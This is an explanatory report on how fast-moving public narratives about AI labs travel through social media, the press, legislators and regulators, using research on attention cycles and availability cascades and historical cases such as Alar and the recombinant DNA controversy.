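# How fast-moving public narratives about AI labs shape and distort policy responses

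## How a story about an AI lab reaches the people who make policy

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments write rules for these labs and buy from them, and officials learn much of what they believe about them from social media and the press. The accounts they find there can change within days. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Over the weekend the prevailing story became that a reckless board was wrecking a successful company, and by Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board.

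Hardly anyone who took a side that weekend knew what the board's complaint was. People with power over a company often have to act, or feel they have to, before they know the facts.

### Narratives, reversals and distorted decisions

A narrative here means a simple account, true or false, of what a company did and why, repeated widely enough that people act on it. Examples are "the board panicked" and "the chief executive misled the board". A reversal happens when the dominant account of a company's conduct turns against it, or back in its favour, within days or weeks.

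Online sentiment is the balance of approval and disapproval in social media posts, while public opinion is what pollsters measure by questioning a sample of the whole population. Officials can easily mistake sentiment for public opinion because posts are free to read and available immediately. Sentiment can also swing without anybody changing their mind. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026), researchers followed the same users of Bluesky, a network similar to X, through a new geopolitical conflict and found that an apparent shift in collective attention can come from a change in who is taking part. If an aide sees ten hostile posts about a lab this week and saw two last week, the additional eight may come from people who have just joined the discussion.

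A policy distortion is a decision that differs from the one the same people would probably have made had they known the facts established later. This is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the decision. Five questions make it less arbitrary and allow comparison between episodes: what people claimed, what those who acted knew at the time, what investigators or courts or the company itself established later, what the decision-makers did, and how much of what they did lasted.

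Responding quickly to a story does not by itself distort policy. If the facts hold up, officials only do sooner what they would have done anyway. In March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have revealed payment details of a small share of subscribers. OpenAI acknowledged the leak, and ten days after it happened Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had other complaints too, and the remedy is debatable, but the leak was real and would have remained a reason to act whatever was discovered later.

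A true story can still mislead people about how large or likely a harm is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people asked for about the same amount to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%. In another, when the description was vivid, people would pay no more to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water if the risk was ten times larger. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments under public pressure neglect probability in the same way. So "what was established later" has to include the size and likelihood of a harm as well as whether it occurred.

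### From a post to a decision

Journalists are usually the first to carry a story out of social media. Reporters who cover AI follow researchers, executives and critics on X, where lab employees often announce things and argue about them in public. A post with thousands of replies gives a reporter a subject, quotations and a sign that people care. The first articles then lead to more. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) describes two mechanisms from earlier media research. Editors who have already covered a subject heavily come to see it as more newsworthy and lower the bar for the next article on it. Outlets also shift their coverage towards stories they see rising elsewhere. To a reader in government, twenty articles look like independent confirmation, though all of them may rest on one thread.

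The tone of news coverage is a poor guide to the seriousness of a charge against an AI lab. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the implied moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between 2022 and September 2024 by outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to draw a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers controlled for the articles' general sentiment. Their model predicted a negative tone in 40.8% of North American articles on other subjects, compared with 33.1% of those about AI. An unflattering story about a lab therefore fits the way North American newsrooms already cover other subjects.

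Legislators seldom read the original thread and rely on aides who each cover many subjects. Aides collect press clippings, tally calls and letters from constituents, and write a short briefing before a hearing or a vote. These briefings tend to omit qualifications because they have to fit on a page. An aide with time to check a story can see whether the major outlets agree, but outlets that copied each other will agree whether or not the story is true. The aide can also call a lobbyist or campaigner, who has an interest in the answer. Researchers have studied separately whether legislators then do what the public seems to want.

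A lab's employees know far more than outsiders about the technology, but often no more about what the board or chief executive has just done, so they too read about their company on their phones. Unlike outsiders, they can act on a story the same day by raising it at a staff meeting, signing a letter or resigning. These actions put pressure on the lab because it cannot quickly replace the people who train its models. Journalists then use what employees post as material for their coverage.

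Executives watch customers and investors. A large customer that has read an alarming story will ask about it before renewing a contract, and the executive has to address what the customer believes, even if the company's engineers know otherwise. This can lead a company to concede a point on which it thinks it is right.

Advocacy groups give angry readers the organisation they lack, and did so before social media. The longest example in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. In June 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read frightening stories about the dump in the Niagara Falls Gazette and went door to door with a petition. In early August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and within weeks the governor, who was in a close re-election campaign, agreed to move 239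 families at the state's expense. Two years later Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years for cleaning up waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been drafting such a law before the newspapers took an interest, but the publicity got it passed. Today a campaign group can link to its petition alongside the story instead of going door to door.

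### Three explanations of public attention

These routes explain how a story travels. Three older theories address why only some stories travel and what lasting effects they have.

The oldest explanation is agenda-setting, the power of the press or the public to decide which issues officials attend to, rather than what they decide. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were talking about. They compared the answers with the news available to those voters and found that the priorities matched closely. They proposed that readers judge how much an issue matters by the length and position of news items about it. The match doesn't show whether the news shaped voters' priorities or the reverse,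 since editors also try to guess what readers care about.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted articles from 115 news sites in six countries by the kind of AI risk they described. Among American outlets, those on the right wrote most about malicious use of AI, and those on the left about social, economic and environmental harm. Two aides who read outlets on opposite sides would therefore come to a meeting with different ideas of what an AI law is for. The sample leans towards free sites because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and many of the rest were missing or behind paywalls.

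*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages, which it calls the issue-attention cycle. At first few people notice the problem, though some experts may already be alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also very confident that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage people gradually realise what a remedy would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, others avoid the thought and others get bored, and by that time another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm. In the last stage the problem stays in the background and returns now and then. Downs gives the Office of Economic Opportunity as an example of what remains. The government set it up during the War on Poverty of the 1960s, while poverty held the public's attention, and it was still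 running programmes after attention had moved on.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea of such a cycle on 2,071 cases in which US federal organisations were founded, replaced or abolished between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which fell during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transportation, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. These counts don't measure whether the organisations achieved anything, and some of the later activity was only reshuffling. The finding still bears directly on AI labs, because the lasting effect of a reversal depends less on how angry people were than on whether someone founded an office, passed a statute or signed a contract while they were angry.

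The availability cascade explains how the alarm builds. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein add two social processes to it. People who know little about a risk adopt the apparent beliefs of others, which is reasonable for each person individually. People who have doubts keep quiet or claim to agree, to avoid disapproval. Each public statement then makes the claim easier to recall and so more plausible to the next person, while the doubts go unheard. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can start a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

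Their account of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer, illustrates the five questions. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, claimed that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer, and the television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The evidence at the time came largely from a half-finished study by the manufacturer, Uniroyal, in which rodents developed more tumours at high doses of a carcinogen found in Alar. The EPA reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, about 26 times lower, but by then demand for apples had collapsed and many school lunchrooms had banned them. The agency later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Later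 that year Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States, after the growers had begged it to, and Alar stayed off the market.

The lost apple sales look like a clear distortion. The withdrawal of Alar is harder to classify, because Uniroyal apparently wanted to avoid the cost of contesting cancellation proceedings it might have lost anyway. The scientific verdict is also disputed. David Rall and Philip Landrigan wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the case against Alar had rested on solid science.

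Officials are subject to the same pressure to conform. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumours of a bomb or a missile spread widely. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that the responsible officials did not believe the rumours but found that denial made them look callous. Within 45 days, a White House commission proposed new security measures, which cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. In 2000, federal investigators concluded that a fuel tank had exploded.

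Kuran and Sunstein chose cases where they thought the alarm was excessive, but they also say that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. People tend to overlook that second point. In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the concept the most important idea he had met in twenty years, and introduced it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Used that way, the term becomes a reason to dismiss any widely repeated warning, including correct ones.

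### How fast attention turns over

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) measured how long hashtags stayed popular on Twitter (now X). From about 43 billion tweets, they took the 50 most used hashtags worldwide for each recorded hour. The average time a hashtag stayed in the top 50 fell by about a third, from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics rose and fell more steeply, though their peaks were no higher. The researchers found the same steepening in film ticket sales, Google searches, Reddit comments and phrases in books, but almost none in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations.

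In one mathematical model of online attention, a topic grows by imitation, in proportion to how much people are already posting about it. Growth slows as people tire of what they have recently read on the topic and as other topics compete for their limited attention. If people produce and consume posts faster, a topic climbs sooner and becomes boring sooner. Its peak depends on the ratio between the two rates, so it stays the same when both rise in proportion. Recommendation algorithms often add to the effect by rewarding short-term engagement, according to the review *Social Physics* (2026).

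The hashtag series ends in 2016, and newer work casts doubt on one part of the explanation. In *Measuring the impact of hits*, Medo and Rozanova (2026) examined whether a hugely popular item takes attention away from the others. On Reddit's world news forum in early 2018, half of a post's comments arrived within five hours and 90% within about fourteen. When a hit appeared, total commenting rose about three and a half times, and the other posts faded only slightly faster than usual, a difference that was not statistically significant. Commenting on those posts dipped at the hit's peak and then recovered. If the same holds for stories about AI companies, a lab in trouble cannot count on a bigger story to draw attention away from it.

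News coverage and searches change more slowly than posts. Searches for the big American stories of 2018 lasted a median of seven days, according to a study by Google Trends, Axios and the design firm Schema, which the media-monitoring company Vuelio summarised in *How long does a news story last?*. Litterer and colleagues identified 98 "media storms", episodes of heavy coverage in many outlets at once, between April 2020 and December 2021. These lasted 15 days on average, with a median of 11, though the definition excluded anything shorter than a week. Coverage most often peaked on the first day. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, found that coverage of twelve American disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025 peaked around the fifth day and returned to its usual level after ten.

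These intervals matter because the people who respond to a story act at different speeds. A board, a chief executive or an agency head can decide within the first week, while the story's meaning is still changing. In Lugos and Gruppi's data, the framing of an event shifted most around the fourth and fifth days. Legislators act later. In the coverage of violent attacks, "legislation" became a prominent word only by the thirtieth day, some three weeks after the volume of articles had returned to normal. By then, legislators are working from whichever version of the story lasted, and much of the public has stopped watching.

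A story can also come back. Thirteen of the 98 storms that Litterer and colleagues studied peaked on the fifteenth day or later, and eight of those built towards a foreseeable event, such as a verdict, an election or the passage of a bill.

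## What research shows about officials, the press and party cues

Researchers can compare politicians' and voters' social media posts day by day to see who took up a subject first. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) did this in *Who Leads?* for the 113th US Congress, which sat in 2013 and 2014. Earlier studies had found a close match between congressional hearings and polls in which people named the country's most important problem, but the polls were monthly, which was too infrequent to show whether Congress or the public moved first.

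### Who leads and who follows in Congress

The researchers collected the 651,116 tweets, excluding retweets, that members sent in those two years, along with the tweets of four groups of American users. The first group was a random sample of about 25,000 accounts. The second, which the researchers called the attentive public, was 10,000 people who followed at least one of five large news outlets. The other two, which they treated as the parties' supporters, were 10,000 people who followed at least three Republican members of Congress and no Democrats, and 10,000 who followed at least three Democrats and no Republicans. The researchers also collected the tweets of the 36 largest American media outlets to account for the influence of the press.

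To find out what all these people were discussing, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. They gave it each day's tweets from each party in each chamber and asked for 100 groups. Some groups were about holidays, such as Thanksgiving or Valentine's Day. Other groups covered the same issue twice because Republicans and Democrats used different words for it, as they did for the 2013 government shutdown. The researchers dropped the holidays, merged the duplicates and kept 46 political issues. They could then estimate the share of tweets from a given group of people that was about each issue on any day.

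The next step was a vector autoregression, a set of linked equations with one for each group. Each equation predicts a group's attention to an issue today from its own and every other group's attention on each of the previous seven days. If Republican members tweet about a subject on Wednesday after tweeting about it since Sunday, the equations attribute Wednesday's tweets to the members' own earlier attention. If the members were silent while Republican supporters discussed it on Monday, and this pattern recurs across 46 issues and 730 days, the equations give the supporters' attention more weight. The equations also include press attention, so they don't attribute the members' tweets to supporters when both groups took the subject from the news.

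Because the groups influence each other, the researchers traced a change in one group's attention through all the equations. The table shows the estimated response of Democrats in Congress when a group goes from ignoring an issue to giving it 10% of its attention, either for one day or from then on. The figures are percentage points of attention, added up over 15 days.

| Group whose attention shifts | After a one-day shift | After a lasting shift |
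|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | 3 | 7 |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| General public | 2 | 4.5 |

Republicans in Congress responded about as strongly to their own supporters but less to the general public, by 1.5 points after a one-day shift and 3 after a lasting one. Voters also responded to politicians, but more weakly. When members of Congress shifted their attention for a day, Republican supporters' attention rose by 0.75 points if the members were Democrats and 1.25 if they were Republicans. When Republican supporters shifted theirs, attention rose by about 3 points among members of each party. But members of Congress tweet about politics far more than voters do, so large shifts are more likely to start with them.

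Barberá and colleagues conclude that members of Congress rarely follow the general public. The table suggests that this is somewhat too strong, since members respond to a one-day shift in the general public's attention two thirds as much as they respond to an equal shift among Democratic supporters. The two groups differ more in how often such shifts happen, because ordinary users pay so little attention to politics that they will seldom give a tenth of their tweets to any one political issue.

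The researchers also fitted a separate model to each issue. Republican members followed their supporters most closely on the troubled launch of the Obamacare website and on the IRS scandal, a 2013 controversy over how the tax agency treated conservative groups. The IRS scandal is probably the issue most like a story about an AI lab, because it concerned the conduct of one organisation.

An aide who relies on press clippings instead of posts hears from much the same people. The mix of issues in the media correlated at 0.79 with the mix among each party's supporters and at 0.55 with the mix in the random sample. Outlets followed the interests of politically engaged readers more than those of members of Congress. Changes in press attention also predicted later changes in the attention of members and supporters better than changes in their attention predicted later changes in the press.

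These findings don't establish cause. If an event moves everybody and supporters tweet about it sooner than politicians, supporters will appear to lead in the equations. Only about 20% of American adults who were online used Twitter, and Barberá and colleagues cite research in which politicians gave social media messages less weight than other communications from constituents. The study also measures what members talked about, not how they voted.

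States have passed most of the American laws on AI, so their legislators matter at least as much as members of Congress here. Several of the same researchers repeated the analysis for state legislators, using 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that state legislators responded consistently to the public in their own state, especially to partisans who followed state politics. They also took up subjects that members of Congress were discussing. State media had a moderate influence, while national outlets such as CNN and Fox News, and Presidents Trump and Biden, had no substantial influence. If that holds for AI, a national news story about a lab reaches state legislators mainly when constituents or members of Congress discuss it.

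### Regulators and the press

Regulators don't stand for election, but the press may still affect them. The best evidence concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In a 2002 paper, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter treated each FDA decision as a choice about when to stop waiting. The agency learns more about a drug with each month of review, but the delay also damages it politically if patients are demanding the drug. It approves the drug when the extra information is no longer worth the political damage. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarises Carpenter's findings on reviews from 1977 to 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease had more media coverage and richer patient groups. Politicians had less influence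 than press coverage and the prominence of the disease.

Approving a new drug might itself generate news coverage, so Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, counted *Washington Post* and broadcast coverage of a disease at the time the company submitted the drug. They analysed 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and found large effects from factors unrelated to publicity. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect a decision three months sooner, because the reviewers knew its work. Each additional 100 FDA staff also shortened a review by 3.3 months, according to the summary by Forrest and colleagues.

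Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency under pressure may prefer to delay. Once the FDA approves a dangerous drug, it cannot repair its reputation, and a quick recall may make things worse by admitting the mistake. Organised patients press for faster approval, but only for a while. After the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, both fundraising and political pressure for further AIDS drugs fell away. With less public interest, later treatments that were arguably better than AZT took longer to be approved until 1992, which hurt the patients who needed them.

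Press coverage can also affect how quickly regulators enforce rules. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, measured how long two FDA divisions took to issue warning letters, which tell a company that it is breaking the rules. Nearly all the press criticism of these divisions was that they enforced too little. When coverage was fairly intense, letters went out faster as it grew more critical and more slowly as it grew more favourable. At other times, the tone of coverage made no difference to the pace.

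These findings are all about the speed of decisions. In a study of 376 FDA advisory committee meetings between 2008 and 2015, which Forrest and colleagues include in their review, media coverage had no association with whether the agency followed its outside advisers. Publicity may therefore bring a decision forward without changing it.

Speed can still do harm. In Ontario, health officials recommended the breast cancer drug trastuzumab several months earlier than usual, after nine weeks of mounting public and media pressure. The minister said officials had not compromised the review, but *External influences and priority-setting for anti-cancer agents* raises the question of what happened to other drugs awaiting a decision. Haste can also lower the quality of a review. After Congress gave the FDA review deadlines in 1992, approvals clustered just before them. Drugs approved in the last two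 months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market later. That pressure came from a statute rather than the press, but both kinds leave reviewers with less time.

This literature is thin. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies that tested outside influences on drug approval, and Carpenter and Mary Olson led eight of them. The bunching before deadlines also biases estimates from statistical models like the one Carpenter used in 2002, which assume that the chance of approval changes smoothly over time. The FDA is also unusually well equipped, with clinical trials and expert committees to consult when a story breaks. Officials who deal with AI labs have much less settled evidence, so press coverage could plausibly affect the substance of their decisions more than it affects the FDA's.

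### Cues from party leaders

People who haven't studied an issue often adopt the position of a politician or expert they trust, whose signal is called an elite cue. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people answer a survey question with whatever comes to mind, which is largely the political messages they have noticed. The people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to agree with party leaders when both parties' leaders agree, and they divide most sharply when the leaders split, because they know their own party's position.

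A single poll can't show whether voters choose a candidate for a policy or adopt the policy because of the candidate. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used surveys that interviewed the same voters more than once. Few voters moved towards the candidate who shared their view on an issue. More often, voters who already preferred a candidate later adopted that candidate's view.

Together with the Twitter evidence, this suggests a feedback loop. Legislators attend most to their own supporters, who take many of their opinions from the party's leaders. When legislators hear widespread anger about an AI company from their party's supporters, they may be hearing a view that their own colleagues recently spread.

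For some years legislators had no such cues on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states around the start of 2022 and examined four debates over AI bills that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. Support crossed party lines, even for binding regulation. They attribute this to the newness of the subject, which neither party had claimed, nor had any established group of lobbyists and committees. A sponsor could therefore choose which policy area to place a bill in, a practice they call subsystem shopping. For instance, the sponsor of a bill on AI in insurance pricing could present it as insurance law and avoid subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions.

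According to the study, four things can bring party loyalties into play. The parties may define the problem differently, for example as bias or as a race with China. They may disagree over the remedy, especially how much power it gives to government. One party may distrust the witnesses, such as technology executives or civil rights groups, whereas both had accepted academics. Or the bill may concern a field like policing, where the parties have fought for decades. Agreement became harder as lobbying became better organised and proposals grew stronger. The study probably overstates how well the parties got along in the early years, because only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part and the case studies cover only bills that passed.

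An event can also move both parties the same way. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, first in spring 2022 and again about a year later, with some 500 in each round. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties halved. The share of officials who expected AI's long-run effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes during that year, but the chance to try ChatGPT for themselves is a likely reason Republican officials moved so far without a party leader telling them to.

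By 2026 Republicans and Democrats differed more than before, at least in their opinions of particular companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of America's most visible brands, reported in May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was one point in 2024. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

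Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two polls and embraced the AI industry, so the change fits Zaller's account. Another possible explanation is that Democrats are more worried about their jobs. Forty per cent of them expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans, and younger people, who lean left, were the most worried of any generation. Anthropic's result does not fit the simple version of the theory. The company had openly defied the Trump administration over military use of its models earlier that year, but its partisan gap was one point. It ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th. Perhaps many respondents had not followed the dispute, or Republicans who disliked the defiance were offset by others who admired it. Only repeated interviews with the same people, like those Lenz used, could settle the matter.

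### Posts as a substitute for public opinion

Political posts come from a small part of the population. A Pew Research Center study of a representative sample of American adults on Twitter in 2018 and 2019 found that 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. The samples in the congressional study are similarly skewed. The 10,000 Democratic supporters wrote about 13.1 million tweets in two years, more than the 11.3 million from 25,000 random users. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the researchers excluded supporters with fewer than 100 tweets.

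Politicians can badly misjudge their constituents' views, even though their careers depend on knowing them. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, 2018) compared survey data on nine issues with what 3,765 American politicians thought their constituents believed. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans overestimated this by more. Broockman and Skovron suggest that part of the reason is who gets in touch, since Republican voters contacted their representatives more. The study didn't cover AI or social media, so it doesn't show which way officials err about AI.

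Opinion about AI as a whole has also been much steadier than the argument online. The share of Americans who told Pew that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited was 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. The jump came at the same time as the one among local officials. The figure hardly moved over the next two years, even as OpenAI dismissed and reinstated its chief executive and California argued over an AI safety bill. The partisan gap in views of OpenAI did widen, but over two years, whereas the average popular hashtag in the Twitter data described earlier lasted about half a day.

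These polls cover AI in general, or a company's reputation once a year, so they don't show what voters think of something a lab just did. A pollster needs days to write questions and interview a sample, and by then an official may have acted. Officials rely on posts instead because nothing else is available, which is a reason to treat posts as evidence of what the most engaged people are saying and the rest of the public's views as unknown.

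### From attention to law

When AI gets more attention, legislators quickly introduce more bills about it. Members of Congress introduced 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, 440% more than in 2022, and 14 of those bills (about 7%) became law that year. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law because its members could not agree on one.

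Eighty per cent of the officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed favoured stricter data privacy rules, and 72% favoured regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Democrats and Republicans expected similar things from AI but differed much more over how to respond. Of all the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, and 30% felt informed enough.

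A legislator in that position can easily introduce a bill to show concern. Passing it means choosing a remedy, which revives old divisions over the size of government. Several states settled for laws that set up a working group to study AI or dealt with one narrow use, such as faked images in political advertising. Jacobson and colleagues left task forces out of their case studies because so little was politically at stake in them.

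## Two earlier controversies: recombinant DNA and Cambridge Analytica

By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to control recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different species, but Congress passed none of them. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That June, California's legislature passed a broad privacy law a week after its text appeared. In both cases, part of what had alarmed people later turned out to be wrong or exaggerated.

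### The scientists' own alarm

The alarm about recombinant DNA began among the people who developed the technique. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz told a summer course about a plan to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people, and Berg dropped that step. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join genes. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists then kept calling Berg to ask for materials, often without having considered the risks.

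*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a public letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings that bacteria carry. Berg and colleagues wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few experimental data on the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

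In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They couldn't measure the risks and spent days disagreeing about which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening, lawyers explained that the scientists could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement that allowed most work to resume under safeguards matched to its apparent danger. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that only four or five people voted against it. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules.

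NIH, under its director Donald Fredrickson, issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4). Some experiments also required strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies later imposed them on the scientists they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

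Sixteen journalists attended Asilomar and agreed to publish nothing until it ended. Fredrickson remembers their reports as respectful, but according to Time's 1977 article *Doomsday*, newspapers across the country then ran scare headlines. The difference may be that the reporters at Asilomar, unlike most of their colleagues, had listened to four days of technical argument.

### The Cambridge moratorium

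Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its biologists objected. On June 8, 1976, a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, noticed the story, and it reached his desk (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. Fifteen days after the article appeared, he opened a public hearing on the laboratory. He told reporters that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the lab. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

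On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. That autumn, Science for the People complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments. Some accounts describe it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but the group wanted a wider ban and had no reason to understate this one.

The council also appointed a review board of residents, none of them a research scientist. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Nobel laureates. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as a training manual for every laboratory and a city committee to oversee the work. It also recommended banning experiments that needed more containment than P3. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a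 complete ban. He and the other eight councillors then all voted to adopt the board's recommendations, as Dalton reported at the time in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The council had stopped the research 29 days after the newspaper story, then taken another seven months to settle on rules close to those the experts had already written.

The moratorium was probably a policy distortion, since five councillors probably wouldn't have voted to stop the work if they had known the experiments were harmless. That doesn't mean they were foolish. Fredrickson argues that people shouldn't judge Asilomar by the absence of accidents, because nobody in 1975 could have known there would be none, and the same applies to the council.

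### Why Congress passed nothing

At first many researchers wanted a federal law, because Cambridge and other university towns were considering their own rules and a single national standard seemed better than dozens of local ones. The main Senate bill, sponsored by Edward Kennedy, went much further than they had hoped. It would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, and six of the members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. Scientific societies attacked the bill in the summer of 1977. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they said it would create needless bureaucracy and give non-biologists too much control.

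By then the evidence had begun to change. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, reported that he had made a strain of *E. coli* so weak that it could multiply only under special laboratory conditions. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, about 50 specialists agreed unanimously that inserting DNA into K-12, the standard laboratory strain, could not make it cause an epidemic. Another 277 scientists signed protests against the bills. Sullivan observed in the *New York Times* (*Legislating the Laboratories*) that the legislation was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the research could be done safely.

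The new evidence doesn't fully explain why the bills failed. The Senate committee filed its report on Kennedy's bill on July 22, 1977, eight days after NIH heard the results of the Falmouth workshop, and a House committee approved its own bill the following spring. The bills then ran into a dispute over preemption, the overriding of state and local laws by federal law. Harvard had just been through the Cambridge moratorium and wanted national standards that no city could exceed. It formed a group called Friends of DNA with two other universities, sent a newsletter to about 75 more and hired a lobbyist. The House bill included an override clause. Kennedy, whose constituents included Cambridge residents, defended the right of local governments to be stricter. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in June 1978 that influential senators disagreed with Kennedy and that he was losing enthusiasm.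 Neither bill reached the floor.

If Congress had agreed about preemption in the summer of 1977, it might well have passed a law. The disagreement and the lobbying delayed legislation until people were less frightened. In February 1978 Berg drafted a second letter, citing more than 250 studies that showed no sign of harm. He never published it because the pressure for legislation was already weakening, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict.

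### Loosening the rules

NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used. Some scientists wanted to make the rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them binding on institutions with NIH funding, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

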